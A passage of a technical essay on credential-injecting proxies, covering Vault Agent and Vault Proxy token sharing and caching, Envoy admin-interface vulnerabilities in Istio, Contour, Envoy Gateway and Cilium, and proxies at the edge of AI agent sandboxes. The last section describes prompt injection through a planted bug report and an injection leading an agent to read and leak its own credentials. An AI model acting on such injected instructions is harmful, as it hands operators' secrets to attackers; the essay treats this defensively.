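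| Unix socket with a file path | Processes that can reach the file and have write permission on it | User and group; process ID if the listener can see the caller's process list; SELinux label where in use | Time, request and those details |
| Abstract Unix socket | Any process that shares the listener's network, whatever its account | The same as for a socket with a path | The same |

Anything else in the log comes from the request, so its reliability depends on who wrote it. Proxies often pass on the original client's address in a header. Cratis' *Trusted Proxies*, the documentation for a proxy that handles logins, tells operators to set how many of these proxies to trust. It warns that setting the number too high makes the audit trail "worse than useless", because the outermost caller can then choose the logged address.

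For a proxy that serves the web shop over a Unix socket, an accurate log entry would show which customer record the shop's account read and when. The entry would look the same whether a customer opened their own account page, an attacker used the picture import, or a library in the shop made the request. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would have to compare the entry's time with the shop's own log, where a malicious library might have left no record.

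## Vault Agent and Vault Proxy: requests that borrow the proxy's token

Whoever runs one of HashiCorp's helpers decides whether local callers may borrow its token, through a setting called use_auto_auth_token. The setting is off by default, and it works the same way in both helpers, Vault Agent and the newer Vault Proxy. (Despite its name, Vault Agent is not an AI agent.)

### Login and renewal

HashiCorp's name for the helper's automatic login is auto-auth. In HashiCorp's *Vault Agent Caching*, a tutorial, Vault Agent runs on a server rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and logs in with an identity that AWS has assigned, so nobody has to put a password on the server first. The agent's log shows this order of events:

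1. The agent starts a listener on port 8200 of the loopback address, without encryption.
2. It logs in to Vault, which takes about a quarter of a second.
3. It starts a renewal process and writes the token it has received to a file called vault-token-via-agent.
4. It renews the token for the first time four milliseconds later.

The file in step 3 weakens the protection against theft, since anyone who can read it can copy the token. HashiCorp says the agent reads the token back from this file when it serves callers, but according to the log, the agent also sets up an in-memory copy for that purpose. If the in-memory copy is enough, an operator who wants to hide the token could leave the file out.

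The agent then waits for requests on its listener and forwards them to the Vault server.

### Which token a request carries

When a request arrives, the helper has to decide whose token to send with it. HashiCorp documents three values for the setting.

| use_auto_auth_token | Request without a token | Request with its own token |
|---|---|---|
| false (the default) | Goes to Vault without one, and Vault refuses it unless it is a login or another of the few requests that need no token | Goes to Vault with the caller's token |
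| true | Goes to Vault with the auto-auth token | Goes to Vault with the caller's token |
| "force" | Goes to Vault with the auto-auth token | Goes to Vault with the auto-auth token, and the helper ignores the caller's |

When `use_auto_auth_token` is false, Vault Agent or Vault Proxy forwards requests without adding its own token. It therefore can't be a confused deputy in this respect, but each workload again needs its own token.

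When `use_auto_auth_token` is set to `true`, a caller can use either its own token or the proxy's. A program whose token covers only a few secrets can send a request without it and get the proxy's access instead, so the token restricts the program only when the program sends it.

When set to "force", the helper ignores even a valid token that would identify the caller to Vault. This can suit a program that won't run without a token, because the operator can give it a worthless one, like the placeholders some AI agents receive. But if a program sends its own token with narrow permissions, its requests get the helper's wider permissions instead.

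What a caller can do with the borrowed token depends on the auto-auth token's policy. HashiCorp's tutorial uses a broad policy that lets a token read, change and delete everything under the path "kv/", obtain AWS credentials, and create and revoke Vault tokens. The tutorial states that a test user has this policy, and the agent's own login appears to have it too, judging by what the agent does with its token.

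In one step, the reader uses curl to ask Vault to revoke a token, without including a token to authenticate the request. The agent's log shows that it added its auto-auth token and forwarded the request. The revocation succeeded, and the agent then cleared everything it had stored for the revoked token. Any other process on that server could have sent the same request if it knew the token to revoke.

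Token creation is more serious. The reader also creates a token through the agent, valid for 12 minutes, but has by then logged in as the test user, so the request uses that user's token. If a caller sent the request without a token, the agent would add its own, and if the agent had the policy above, Vault would return a new token with, by default, the same policies as the agent's. The caller could use the new token on another machine until it expired or someone revoked it or its parent. Hiding the auto-auth token from the caller would therefore achieve very little.

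### Two applications behind one proxy

Suppose application A needs two secrets from Vault, application B needs five others, and each secret has its own path. If A and B have separate proxies with separate tokens, and each application can reach only its own proxy, A can read two paths and B can read five. Counting each path an application can read as one permission, there are seven permissions, all necessary.

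If applications A and B share a proxy with the setting at true, the proxy's token has to cover all seven paths, so each application can read all seven. Seven of their 14 combined permissions are unnecessary, because A can read B's five secrets and B can read A's two.

The number of excess permissions grows quickly with the number of applications. If n applications each need k paths of their own, they need nk permissions in total. Behind one shared proxy, each application gets access to all nk paths, for a total of n²k permissions, so (n − 1)nk are unnecessary. For example, ten applications that each use three secrets need 30 permissions in total but get 300.

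Overlap reduces the excess a little. If one of A's two secrets is also one of B's five, the token covers six paths. Together the applications then have 12 permissions but need only seven, so five are unnecessary.

A better policy on the Vault server can't fix this, because Vault applies the policy attached to the token and both applications use the same token. The server's audit log can't distinguish the applications either. If someone reads one of B's secrets, such as a payment key, the log entry identifies the proxy's token but doesn't show whether the request came from A or B.

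The agent's log doesn't help much in identifying the process that made a request. In HashiCorp's tutorial, even at the "debug" level, which is more detailed than the default, the entry for a request has only the path, the type of request and what the agent did with it.

In March 2026, HashiCorp's documentation for Vault Proxy stated that one proxy per application was "very strongly recommended" when the auto-auth token is in use. HashiCorp explained that Vault can't distinguish requests from several applications when they come through a single proxy. If applications do share a proxy, it recommended leaving the setting at false. A and B would then each need their own token, and Vault could limit A to its two paths and B to its five, and log their requests separately.

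The proxy cannot enforce this advice. When the setting is true, it serves a second application exactly as it served the first.

It isn't clear whether HashiCorp still gives the warning. A September 2026 copy of the same documentation lacks it, but such copies sometimes lose notes that a web page sets apart in a box. The example configuration in that copy is still for a proxy "dedicated to a single application", and it uses a Unix socket.

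Operators who use Vault Agent, the older helper, may never have seen the warning. In March 2026, HashiCorp's *Use Vault Agent as an API proxy* had the same token rules but no advice about sharing, and its example sets "force" on a loopback port. The same is true of OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault.

Running one proxy per application also isn't enough if the applications can reach each other's proxies. If both proxies run in the same pod, with A's on port 8100 and B's on port 8101, either application can connect to either port, so each can still read all seven secrets. The audit log now shows which proxy handled each request but not which application sent it, so an investigator who assumes they match could blame the wrong application. The operator can prevent this, for example, by running each application and its proxy in a separate pod, or by having each proxy listen on a Unix socket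 that only one application's account can open.

### The response cache

A helper can also cache Vault's replies and use them to answer later requests. This makes requests faster and reduces the load on the server, but it raises the question of whether one caller can receive what another fetched.

HashiCorp's *Vault Proxy caching overview* describes two kinds of caching. The first covers new tokens and leased secrets, credentials that Vault generates on request and that expire after a set time. An empty cache block in the configuration file is enough to turn it on. The second covers stored secrets, such as a password someone saved in Vault.

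For leased secrets, the proxy identifies repeated requests by hashing the whole request, including its headers and body, into a short fingerprint. If it has a reply stored under the same hash, it returns that reply. A small difference, such as the same parameters in another order, changes the hash, so the proxy sends the request to Vault.

In HashiCorp's tutorial, the reader requests AWS credentials without sending a token, and the agent uses its auto-auth token to fetch credentials from Vault that are valid for an hour. When the reader repeats the command, the agent returns the same access key and secret key, and its log shows that the response came from the cache.

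The tutorial doesn't demonstrate sharing between applications, because the same person makes both requests. But the hash covers the request's contents and not the process that sent it. If A and B both use the auto-auth token and send identical requests, the second to ask should receive the credentials that Vault issued for the first. This is an inference from HashiCorp's description of the cache. Applications written with different software would often send slightly different headers, and each would then get its own credentials.

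When B's permissions come from the same token as A's, the cache gives B nothing it couldn't have got from Vault. But it does make the two applications share an AWS key, when Vault would otherwise have issued each its own. Amazon then can't tell their activity apart in its records, just as Vault can't tell the applications apart, and if the operator revokes the key because of something A did, B loses it too.

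The problem doesn't arise when each application sends its own token, since the tokens make the headers different and so the hashes too.

Stored secrets follow a different rule, described in HashiCorp's *Vault Proxy static secret caching*. Caching them is off by default and requires Vault Enterprise, the paid edition. The proxy keeps one copy of each secret and a record of which tokens have successfully read it. Each token must successfully request the secret from Vault once before the proxy can serve it from the cache, so an application can't get a cached secret just because another application has read it with a different token.

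With the auto-auth token, though, all callers share one token, so after A has read a secret, B can get it from the proxy without any request to Vault. Vault's audit log includes only requests that reach the server, so it may contain one entry for several reads. In the earlier example, the log could have an entry for B's payment key at nine in the morning, when B fetched it, but none for A's read an hour later.

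The cache also delays the effect of revoking a permission. By default, the proxy checks with Vault every five minutes whether each token may still read the secrets it has read before, and it answers from the cache between checks. HashiCorp's sample configuration, which also forces the auto-auth token on every caller, sets the interval to an hour. If an operator narrows the token's policy during an attack, the change could take up to an hour to apply fully to cached secrets.

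The proxy's replies also leak a little information about other callers. One header indicates whether the secret came from the cache, and another gives the age of the cached copy in seconds. If A requests a secret for the first time and gets a 40-minute-old cached copy, A learns that another caller had already read it.

### Clearing the cache, stopping the helper and reading its metrics

Some commands sent to the listener control the proxy itself and never reach Vault. One clears the cache, entirely or for a particular token, path or lease. The sample request for this command in HashiCorp's documentation includes no token to authenticate the sender, only the token whose cached replies the proxy should delete.

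Clearing the cache also makes the helper stop renewing the cleared leases. In the tutorial, the reader clears one AWS credential from the cache, and the log shows the agent stopping its renewal. An application using that credential would lose access when the lease ran out, in that case within an hour, unless it requested a new one. If any caller can send the clear command, A could do this to B.

Another command shuts the proxy down. HashiCorp's *What is Vault Proxy?* states that this command needs no authorization and recommends enabling it only on trusted interfaces. It is off by default, and the operator enables it separately for each listener. It could be useful in a pod that runs one batch job, since the job can stop its sidecar when it finishes. On a shared proxy, it would let any caller cut off all the others. Shutting down the proxy doesn't revoke credentials, so those that applications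 already have continue to work until they expire.

HashiCorp's sample configuration turns this command on for a Unix socket and leaves it off for the loopback port beside it. Such an arrangement makes sense if the operator restricts who can open the socket. (The sample uses the name of the setting from Vault Agent, agent_api, where the Vault Proxy documentation lists proxy_api, so an operator should check that it works before relying on it.)

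These commands give the caller control over the helper, not the helper's permissions in Vault. They don't use the auto-auth token, so a narrower token policy would make no difference.

A listener can also have the role metrics_only, in which it offers only statistics about the helper and forwards nothing to Vault. HashiCorp's example has a normal listener on port 8100 and a metrics_only listener on port 3000. A monitoring system that connects to port 3000 can collect the statistics without being able to borrow the token. This is useful when the operator wants to open the metrics port to other machines. It does little about programs in the same pod, because they can connect to port 8100 instead.

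The statistics include counts of successful logins, forwarded requests, errors and cache hits, but HashiCorp lists none that counts requests by caller, so they are little help in detecting misuse.

### The X-Vault-Request header

Vault Agent and Vault Proxy have one optional check on incoming requests, require_request_header, which is off by default. When it is on, they answer any request without the header "X-Vault-Request: true" with a 412 "Precondition Failed" error and don't forward the request to Vault. HashiCorp introduced the check in Vault 1.3 as an additional layer of protection against server-side request forgery.

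The check stops an attacker who controls only the request's address. An attacker who enters the helper's address in the shop's picture import can't change the headers the shop's code sends. Those headers don't include X-Vault-Request, so the helper refuses the request before adding a token.

Any program that composes its own request can add the header. Its value is always "true", which HashiCorp publishes in its documentation, and HashiCorp's tutorial includes the header in a curl command. Application A can send it when it asks for B's secrets, and so can a malicious library inside either application. The header distinguishes a program that meant to talk to Vault from a picture importer that was tricked into it, but it doesn't prove that the sender is authorized.

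Turning on the check takes little effort, but every program that uses the listener then has to send the header, so the operator may have to change some of them. An operator who counts 412 errors to detect forged requests may also count unrelated errors. According to HashiCorp, Vault Enterprise returns the same code when a server's copy of the data is out of date, and the helper retries those requests.

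The check doesn't apply to metrics_only listeners, which have no access to secrets.

### From Vault Agent to Vault Proxy

The setting that lets requests use the agent's token, `use_auto_auth_token`, began as a caching option. An older version of HashiCorp's documentation page *Vault Agent* put it in the cache block of the configuration file and didn't list proxying among the agent's main features. A later version gave the API proxy its own block, but a note on another setting still described proxying as identical in function to caching "for historical reasons". This may explain why the tutorial on using the agent's token is about performance.

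In June 2023, HashiCorp deprecated the API proxy in Vault Agent and told users to move to Vault Proxy. Its *Feature deprecation notice and plans* first put the announcement in Vault 1.14, the end of support in 1.16 and removal in 1.17. HashiCorp missed that removal date, and by March 2026 its *Deprecation notices* listed April 2024 as the end of support and the second quarter of 2026 as the expected removal date.

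In March 2026, HashiCorp listed the feature as "pending removal", a phase in which, by its definition, features fail and log errors. But the feature's own documentation from the same month described deprecated features as functional.

HashiCorp doesn't appear to have removed it in the second quarter, or by November. HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026) list no features as retired in version 2.0.0, released on 14 April 2026, and don't mention the removal in the entries up to version 2.2.2, released on 11 November. The 20 November version of HashiCorp's *Important changes*, which warns operators about anything that might break when they upgrade, doesn't mention it either.

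A change in version 2.2.2 suggests that the feature still existed. Since that version, web pages that Vault returns "through Vault Agent or Vault Proxy" no longer work interactively in a browser. A browser would normally receive such a page from Vault Agent only if the agent was still forwarding requests. HashiCorp gives no reason for the change, but it may have some security value, because scripts on a page served from the agent's or proxy's own address could send it more requests and read the replies, as in DNS rebinding.

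OpenBao has also kept the API proxy in its agent. In August 2026, the agent's documentation still described the feature but said the project would deprecate it in a future release. Like Vault, OpenBao recommends its separate proxy program instead.

Moving from Vault Agent to Vault Proxy doesn't change which callers the helper trusts. The three values of use_auto_auth_token, the X-Vault-Request check and the metrics_only role work the same way in both programs. The shutdown command does too, except that its address differs. In the example with A and B, moving a shared Vault Agent to Vault Proxy with the same settings leaves the same 14 permissions in place.

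According to HashiCorp's comparison, only Vault Agent can write secrets into files and pass them to a program as environment variables, and only Vault Proxy can cache stored secrets. An operator who needs only the files can run Vault Agent without letting callers borrow its token. The workload can then read the secrets in files it has access to but can't request others. However, it holds real copies of those secrets, which an attacker could steal.

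An operator can also set Vault Proxy to confine requests to one namespace (a separate section of a Vault Enterprise server) and the namespaces inside it. If the operator configures ns1 and a caller asks for ns2, the request goes to ns1/ns2. This limits where callers can use the borrowed token, but it applies equally to every caller, so it doesn't separate A from B if both keep their secrets in ns1.

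HashiCorp has done more on the server. Vault 2.1.0, released in September 2026, made identities for AI agents generally available, but its release notes list no change to how Vault Agent or Vault Proxy identifies a local caller.

### Evidence of misuse

HashiCorp's documentation and 2026 release notes describe no case in which a program used a shared proxy to read another program's secrets. The warning about sharing cites only the fact that Vault can't tell the applications apart. The case against a shared proxy, including the arithmetic above, therefore rests on how HashiCorp says the product works.

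The release notes do report flaws in the policy rules that are supposed to limit every token, including a helper's. Version 2.1.2, in October 2026, fixed inconsistent evaluation that could let a request get around a rule denying access. Version 2.2.2 made such rules case-insensitive, so a rule that denies access to "secret/data/example" also covers "secret/data/EXAMPLE". HashiCorp doesn't say whether anyone exploited either flaw. Both are a reason to list the paths a shared proxy's token may read, rather than allow a wide range and deny a few.

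The absence of reports is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because such misuse is hard to detect. The address in the log may reveal a stolen token used from an unfamiliar machine, but when A reads B's payment key through the shared proxy, Vault receives a valid request from the usual address, with a token whose policy allows the read. An alert on refused requests would not fire, and if the secret was already in the proxy's cache, Vault would receive no request.

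## Envoy's admin port: control of the proxy for whoever can connect

A program that connects to an Envoy proxy's admin interface gets control of the proxy itself, whereas one that borrows Vault Agent's token gets that token's access to a Vault server. The admin interface is a set of web addresses, called endpoints, for inspecting and controlling a running Envoy. A caller can use them to change how the proxy behaves or shut it down, but the interface doesn't add a credential to the caller's requests or pass them to other services.

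Narrowing the proxy's credential gives no protection here, as with the commands that control Vault Agent. But operators have to enable Vault Agent's shutdown command separately. Envoy's admin interface is also optional, but turning it on to read statistics also enables the shutdown endpoint, unless the operator writes a list of permitted endpoints.

### What a caller can do with the endpoints

Envoy's *Administration interface* documents about thirty endpoints. The table groups the main ones by what they let a caller do.

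| Use | What the caller can read or change | Request type |
|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | The ports Envoy listens on, its routing rules, the servers it sends traffic to and its startup options | GET |
| Read certificate data | The file name, serial number, covered names and remaining days of each TLS certificate | GET |
| Read statistics | Counts of requests, connections and errors, and memory use | GET |
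| Change logging | How much detail each part of Envoy writes to its log | POST |
| Change settings | Values that Envoy consults while it runs, with almost immediate effect | POST |
| Drain traffic | Whether Envoy passes health checks, and whether it goes on accepting connections | POST |
| Stop the process | Envoy exits | POST |

Envoy makes changes only in response to POST requests, the type that web forms usually send. It returns an error if a caller asks for a change with a GET request, the type a browser sends when someone follows a link. This limits the harm from server-side request forgery. The shop's picture import would normally send a GET request to whatever address a seller enters, so a seller who entered the admin port's address could read the proxy's configuration but couldn't stop the proxy.

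The rule doesn't stop the log collector in the same pod, which can send any type of request. It doesn't stop cross-site request forgery either, because a malicious page can submit a form to a loopback address. Because of this attack, Envoy's documentation says that machines with access to the admin interface should be attached only to a secure network.

A caller can also cut off an application in ways that are harder to notice than stopping Envoy. If Envoy's health check filter is in use, one endpoint makes Envoy fail every health check it receives, however the operator has configured the checks. A load balancer that relies on those checks would send traffic elsewhere, even though every process on the machine was still running. Another endpoint closes the ports on which Envoy accepts traffic. Envoy then doesn't let anyone add or change ports for traffic in the same direction, so someone would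 probably have to restart it.

Two admin endpoints could expose the credential that Envoy adds to requests. The logging endpoint lets a caller make Envoy's log more detailed. If the log then includes request headers, it may include the credential, although the caller would still need a way to read the log. The tap endpoint lets a caller record live traffic, but only if the operator has loaded an extension for it and allowed the admin interface to configure that extension. An operator who does this on a credential-injecting proxy should check whether the recordings contain the credential, because if they do, anyone who can connect to the admin port could steal it.

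### Access controls in Envoy

Envoy's quick-start guide warns that the admin endpoint has no authentication and that "it is essential that you limit access to it".

Envoy's *Bootstrap (proto)*, the reference for the file that Envoy reads at startup, lists the settings an operator can use for this:

- **The address.** If the operator specifies no address, Envoy doesn't start an admin server. The quick-start guide uses port 9901 of the loopback address. The operator can also choose a Unix socket.
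- **A list of permitted paths, called allow_paths.** Envoy answers requests for any other path with a 403 "Forbidden" error. Without a list, every endpoint is available.
- **An access log.** The operator chooses where Envoy records requests to the admin server, or discards the records.

None of these settings identifies the caller. The list of paths applies to every caller, so an operator can't let the monitoring system read statistics while keeping them from the log collector.

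The list also needs care. The example in the reference permits every path that begins with "/healthcheck". This would suit an operator whose monitoring uses those endpoints, but it also lets any caller make Envoy fail its health checks, which could take the proxy out of service. The example also permits the configuration dump.

If an operator only needs to know whether Envoy is ready, a list containing only the readiness path removes nearly all the risk. Envoy recommends the setting for this kind of limited use. Products that install Envoy for their users and need the admin interface themselves are harder cases, since most of their users never see the startup file.

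### Istio's sidecar and port 15000

Istio's Envoy sidecars open their admin interface on port 15000 of the loopback address, which the application and every other container in the pod can reach. Binding to loopback blocks connections from other machines, but the programs most likely to misuse the port are inside the pod.

In July 2020, Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine Istio, and four consultants spent 50 person-days on version 1.6.5. *Istio Security Assessment* (Manning, Dileo et al., 2020) lists as a key finding that the exposed admin port would let a malicious workload override or compromise its own Istio configuration.

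Their detailed entry is milder. It rates the risk as low and notes that the interface offers few direct means of doing anything dangerous. Recording traffic, for example, requires an extension that Istio doesn't load by default. The consultants demonstrated only read access, using one request from an application's container to obtain the sidecar's whole configuration except for its certificates' private keys.

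Elsewhere in the report, the consultants describe how a workload could do more than read from the admin port. It could shut Envoy down and then open Envoy's ports itself, since containers in a pod share one set of port numbers. Kubernetes would normally restart the sidecar, but the new Envoy couldn't open ports that another program was already using. Connections that Envoy was supposed to check for Istio would then reach the workload unchecked. A workload could therefore "override" its configuration by replacing the program that enforces it.

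The workload could also get real credentials without using the admin port. Manning and colleagues found that Istio had no strong way to ensure that only the sidecar could collect the workload's identity certificates. A workload could bypass its proxy, connect to Istio's control plane and request them. The sidecar therefore did not reliably keep the identity's private key from the application.

They recommended turning the admin interface off by default or, if Istio needed it, moving it to a Unix socket behind a listener that would authenticate each request before passing it on. They also printed the relevant part of Istio's Envoy configuration, which sends the admin server's access log to /dev/null. Unix discards anything written there, so the log would have kept no record of a workload using the port.

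Istio kept port 15000 open on localhost, and its *Security Best Practices* still concludes that "there is no trust boundary between the sidecar and application." Istio did restrict a similar interface, the control plane's debugging interface, which the consultants had found any pod in a default cluster could reach. It now requires callers there to authenticate by default. The difference makes sense if each pod is a single principal, because the control plane's interface was open to other pods and port 15000 isn't.

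Istio's security boundary is that a client can't bypass another pod's sidecar. If the shop and a payment service run in separate pods, the payment service's own Envoy still checks requests from the shop, even if an attacker has replaced the shop's Envoy. But if the operator relies on the shop's Envoy to keep the shop from contacting unapproved servers, a malicious library in the shop can remove that limit. Istio acknowledges this and advises operators to enforce outbound limits at a separate gateway, with network rules that block every other outbound route.

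Istio treats a workload and its sidecar as one principal, so a workload that stops its own sidecar isn't exploiting a confused deputy. Envoy obeys the workload directly and doesn't act for it anywhere else. If the pod also contains the log collector, the log collector can stop the shop's proxy, even though the operator may well think of the log collector and the shop as separate principals. The flaw in that case is missing authentication, and no deputy is involved because the log collector sends the command directly to Envoy.

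### Contour: Envoy connects to its own admin port

Contour configures Envoy to carry traffic from the internet to applications in a Kubernetes cluster. It kept Envoy's admin interface inside the Envoy container. In July 2021 its maintainers disclosed a way around this restriction (CVE-2021-32783), which Josh Ferrell of VMware had reported.

In Kubernetes, applications normally find each other through entries called Services. A Service of the type ExternalName contains only a name, and traffic for the Service goes to whatever address that name has. A developer might use one to give a database outside the cluster a convenient local name. The attack works as follows:

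1. A developer with permission to create Services creates an ExternalName Service with the name "localhost".
2. Contour reads the entry and configures Envoy to send traffic for that Service to "localhost".
3. Envoy looks up the name and gets the loopback address, which from inside its container leads back to Envoy.
4. Requests that arrive from outside for that Service now reach the admin interface.

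According to Contour's release notes for version 1.17.1, the flaw led Envoy to expose its own admin interface to the internet. GitHub's advisory, *ExternalName Services can be used to gain access to Envoy's admin interface* (2021), says an attacker could shut Envoy down, drain its traffic, change its routing or learn which secrets it used. GitHub rates the flaw as high severity, mostly because of the shutdown, which would cut off every application that received its traffic through Envoy.

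This case meets all the conditions for a confused deputy. Envoy could connect to the loopback address inside its container, which the developer could not reach directly. The developer chose the target by writing a name in the Service, and Envoy used its loopback access for strangers just as it would have for its operator. The developer was entitled to have Envoy forward traffic to outside servers, but nobody meant that to include Envoy's own controls. As with the picture import, the authority came from a position on the network. Unusually, the deputy was also the program the attacker wanted to reach.

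The two classifications listed in NVD's *CVE-2021-32783 Detail* roughly agree. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, labels the flaw as letting an outsider control a reference to a resource elsewhere, which describes the developer's choice of target. GitHub labels it "Confused Deputy", which describes the program that acted on that choice.

Contour now ignores ExternalName Services unless the operator enables them, and even then it rejects obvious names for the local machine. Its maintainers call this filter "a porous control". Anyone who owns a domain can point a name under it at the loopback address, and the Contour project publishes such a name for testing. The maintainers wrote that they could never stop the attack completely while the admin interface was accessible on localhost, which they expected to be the case "for some time if not forever".

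Hardy rejected a similar patch that would have made his compiler refuse certain file names, partly because users sometimes had good reasons to use those names. Contour's users also had a good reason to use ExternalName Services that lead to localhost. The maintainers had previously suggested them as a way for Envoy to reach a sidecar that checks users' logins, and the fix broke that setup.

Operators had no easy workaround. Kubernetes' ordinary permissions can allow or forbid a developer to create Services, but they can't forbid only one type. Developers who use Contour need to create Services, so an operator would have to add a program that inspects each new one.

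A later change does more to limit the damage because it restricts what anyone who reaches the port can do. Contour's *Accessing the Envoy Administration Interface* describes an interface on port 9001 of the loopback address that offers eleven read-only endpoints and leaves out shutdown and draining. A developer who got a disguised local name past the filter and had Envoy connect to that port could now read the configuration but couldn't stop the proxy.

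### Envoy Gateway: from the metrics path to everything else

Envoy Gateway, another program that sets up and manages Envoy proxies in Kubernetes, had a flaw with a similar outcome. Its proxies had a port, open to the rest of the cluster, that was meant to give monitoring systems only the statistics from Envoy's admin interface. GitHub's *Envoy Admin Interface Exposed through prometheus metrics endpoint* (2025) explains that anyone with access to the cluster could use this port to run admin commands. The flaw, CVE-2025-24030, has a severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

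The attack is a path traversal. In a file path or web address, two dots mean "go up one level". The attacker sends a path that begins with the permitted statistics path, uses two dots to go back up, and then names a different endpoint. This lets the attacker extract the proxy's configuration or terminate Envoy. The severity rating is based on the attacker needing no login.

GitHub doesn't state what the port checked, but the recommended workaround makes it fairly clear. It changes a listener in Envoy's startup configuration so that Envoy simplifies each path before using it, which resolves the dots, and accepts only GET requests whose simplified path exactly matches the statistics path. Before the change, Envoy apparently accepted any path with the right beginning and passed it on with the dots intact. The admin interface then resolved the dots and served the endpoint they led to. Version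 1.2.6 fixed the flaw.

The same kind of mismatch can undermine access rules elsewhere. In Istio's example, a rule denies requests for /data/secret. Envoy lets through a request for /data//secret because the extra slash keeps it from matching the rule, but the application behind Envoy treats the two paths as the same.

It is also a reason to be careful with `allow_paths`. Envoy's reference recommends prefix matching for endpoints that people often query with parameters, and says that Envoy compares the entries with the request's path. It doesn't specify whether Envoy resolves dot segments such as `..` before comparing them, so an exact match is safer where it is practical.

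Envoy was a confused deputy here as well. The caller was allowed to read statistics and chose the path, and Envoy's listener used its own access to the admin interface to fetch whatever the path led to. GitHub classifies the flaw as CWE-419, which covers administrative channels that a product fails to protect. That is accurate, but it omits that the attacker got in by giving a misleading path to the listener that was supposed to restrict access to the admin interface.

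### Cilium: a Unix socket open to everyone

Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes, starts an Envoy when an operator turns on its layer 7 features, which handle traffic by the contents of web requests as well as by address. This Envoy runs on the machine itself, called a node, outside the applications' pods. Its admin interface was on a Unix socket file named admin.sock. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49445* (2026) reports that the socket was world-accessible, so every account on the node had permission to use it.

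An attacker running a process on the node could terminate Envoy, disrupt traffic in the cluster and, in some deployments, obtain TLS secrets. The flaw affected Cilium whether Envoy ran inside Cilium's own process or separately. Cilium fixed it in versions 1.17.14, 1.18.8 and 1.19.2. GitLab published an entry for the flaw on 6 July 2026 with a severity score of 9.2 (critical).

NCC Group rated an open admin port in Istio as low risk, while an open admin socket in Cilium scored 9.2. The two ratings use different scales, but the situations also differ. An Istio workload gets control of the proxy in its own pod, which mostly harms the workload itself. A process on a Cilium node gets control of a proxy that handles other applications' traffic, and it may be able to read their keys. But the 9.2 score assumes that the attacker is already running code on the node. A process in an ordinary container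 could not normally open the socket unless the operator had shared the socket's directory with it.

In Cilium's flaw, the attacker opens the socket directly and sends Envoy a command. No other program uses its own access on the attacker's behalf, so the flaw doesn't fit the definition of a confused deputy. GitLab classifies it as missing authorization, and NVD's *CVE-2026-49445 Detail* (2026) lists it as an incorrect permission on a critical resource. Under either classification, the fix is to restrict who can open the socket. With Contour's flaw, restricting who could connect to the admin port would have achieved little, because Envoy itself made the connection.

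Contour and Cilium both tried to keep the admin interface local. Contour put it on the loopback address, but Envoy itself connected to it on an outsider's behalf. Cilium put it on a Unix socket, but the socket file's permissions let every account connect.

A Unix socket would probably have prevented the attack on Contour, since an ExternalName Service can point to a network address but not to a file. NCC Group had recommended a socket for Istio a year earlier. But a socket would not have helped Envoy Gateway, because its listener had to reach the admin interface to serve the statistics and would have passed the attacker's path to a socket too. NCC Group's recommendation for Istio has the same weakness, since the authenticating listener in front of the socket would have to get every decision right.

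### Whether the admin interface reveals secrets

The advisories seem to differ on what an attacker can read. For Contour, GitHub says the attack reveals that a secret exists, such as the key pair behind a TLS certificate, but can't reveal its content. NCC Group's consultants found the same in Istio, where the configuration didn't include private keys. In Cilium, however, the attacker may get the TLS secrets, and GitHub warns that a configuration taken from Envoy Gateway may contain confidential data.

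The documentation for the configuration dump offers a likely explanation. Before Envoy returns the configuration, it tries to blank out the private key and password fields of any certificates it finds. It can do this only where the configuration is strongly typed, meaning that a definition specifies what each field contains. Envoy has also had an older kind of field that holds free-form data. If an operator or a product puts a certificate in one of those, Envoy may not recognise the private key and may print it with the rest of the configuration. Envoy's maintainers advise people to move to the newer fields for this reason.

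So the same endpoint can give an attacker only the names of secrets in one installation and the keys themselves in another. This fits GitLab's statement that exposure in Cilium depends on the deployment's configuration, but it is still an inference, because neither GitLab nor NVD explains which settings expose the keys or whether the keys come from the configuration dump at all. NVD's entry omits the dependence on configuration and lists exposing TLS secrets among the things an attacker can do. An operator might assume from that entry alone that every affected cluster had leaked its keys, or from the Contour advisory alone that none could.

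The warning about the dump also mentions only certificates, not other secrets such as an API key that an operator writes into a rule that adds a header to outgoing requests. Such a rule is a simple way to build a credential-injecting proxy. If the key appears in the dump, any program that can reach the admin port can copy it and use it from another machine, so hiding it from the application does not protect it. An operator can test for this by putting a dummy key in the configuration, requesting the dump and searching for the key.

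## Agent sandboxes: a proxy that answers the agent itself

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as running a shell command or calling a web service, and the surrounding software carries it out. Developers usually confine those actions to an agent sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can open and which servers it can reach. The sandbox can be a container, a virtual machine or a set of operating-system restrictions on a process.

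An agent often needs private services outside its sandbox, so operators put a credential-injecting proxy at the sandbox's edge, much like the sidecar beside the web shop. The shop's requests come from code that its programmers wrote, and customers fill in some details. But an agent composes each request as it works, partly from text it has just read, which a stranger may have written.

Anthropic defines prompt injection as instructions embedded in content that an agent processes. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, gives an example in *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*. An attacker opens an issue (a public bug report) on a code repository and writes instructions into it. When an agent assigned to resolve issues reads the report, the model receives the attacker's words alongside the developer's and may act on both. Anthropic designs its models to resist this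 but still recommends other defences.

Credentials kept inside the sandbox are easy to steal by prompt injection. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection then "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". With the stolen tokens, an attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign them work. Anthropic therefore moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

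### One call through a substituting proxy

Infisical describes how a substituting proxy handles a call to GitHub, the code-hosting service. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the documentation for another company's agent platform, adds detail on the encryption. Together they give this sequence:

1. The operator stores the real GitHub token on the proxy's side and writes a rule that links it to api.github.com. The agent gets an environment variable containing a placeholder, such as `__github_token__`.
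2. The agent runs a program that calls GitHub. The program reads the variable and puts the placeholder in the Authorization header, as it would a real token.
3. The request goes to the proxy instead of GitHub. In Infisical's design, an environment variable called HTTPS_PROXY tells programs to send their traffic there.
4. The proxy presents its own certificate for api.github.com, which the sandbox's settings tell programs to trust, and decrypts the request.
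5. The proxy finds the rule for api.github.com and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
6. The proxy opens a new encrypted connection to GitHub and forwards the request, which GitHub treats as an ordinary call from the token's owner.
7. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy to the agent.

A program can ignore HTTPS_PROXY and connect to GitHub directly, if the sandbox's network allows it. That doesn't expose the token, because the program has only the placeholder to send, which GitHub would refuse.

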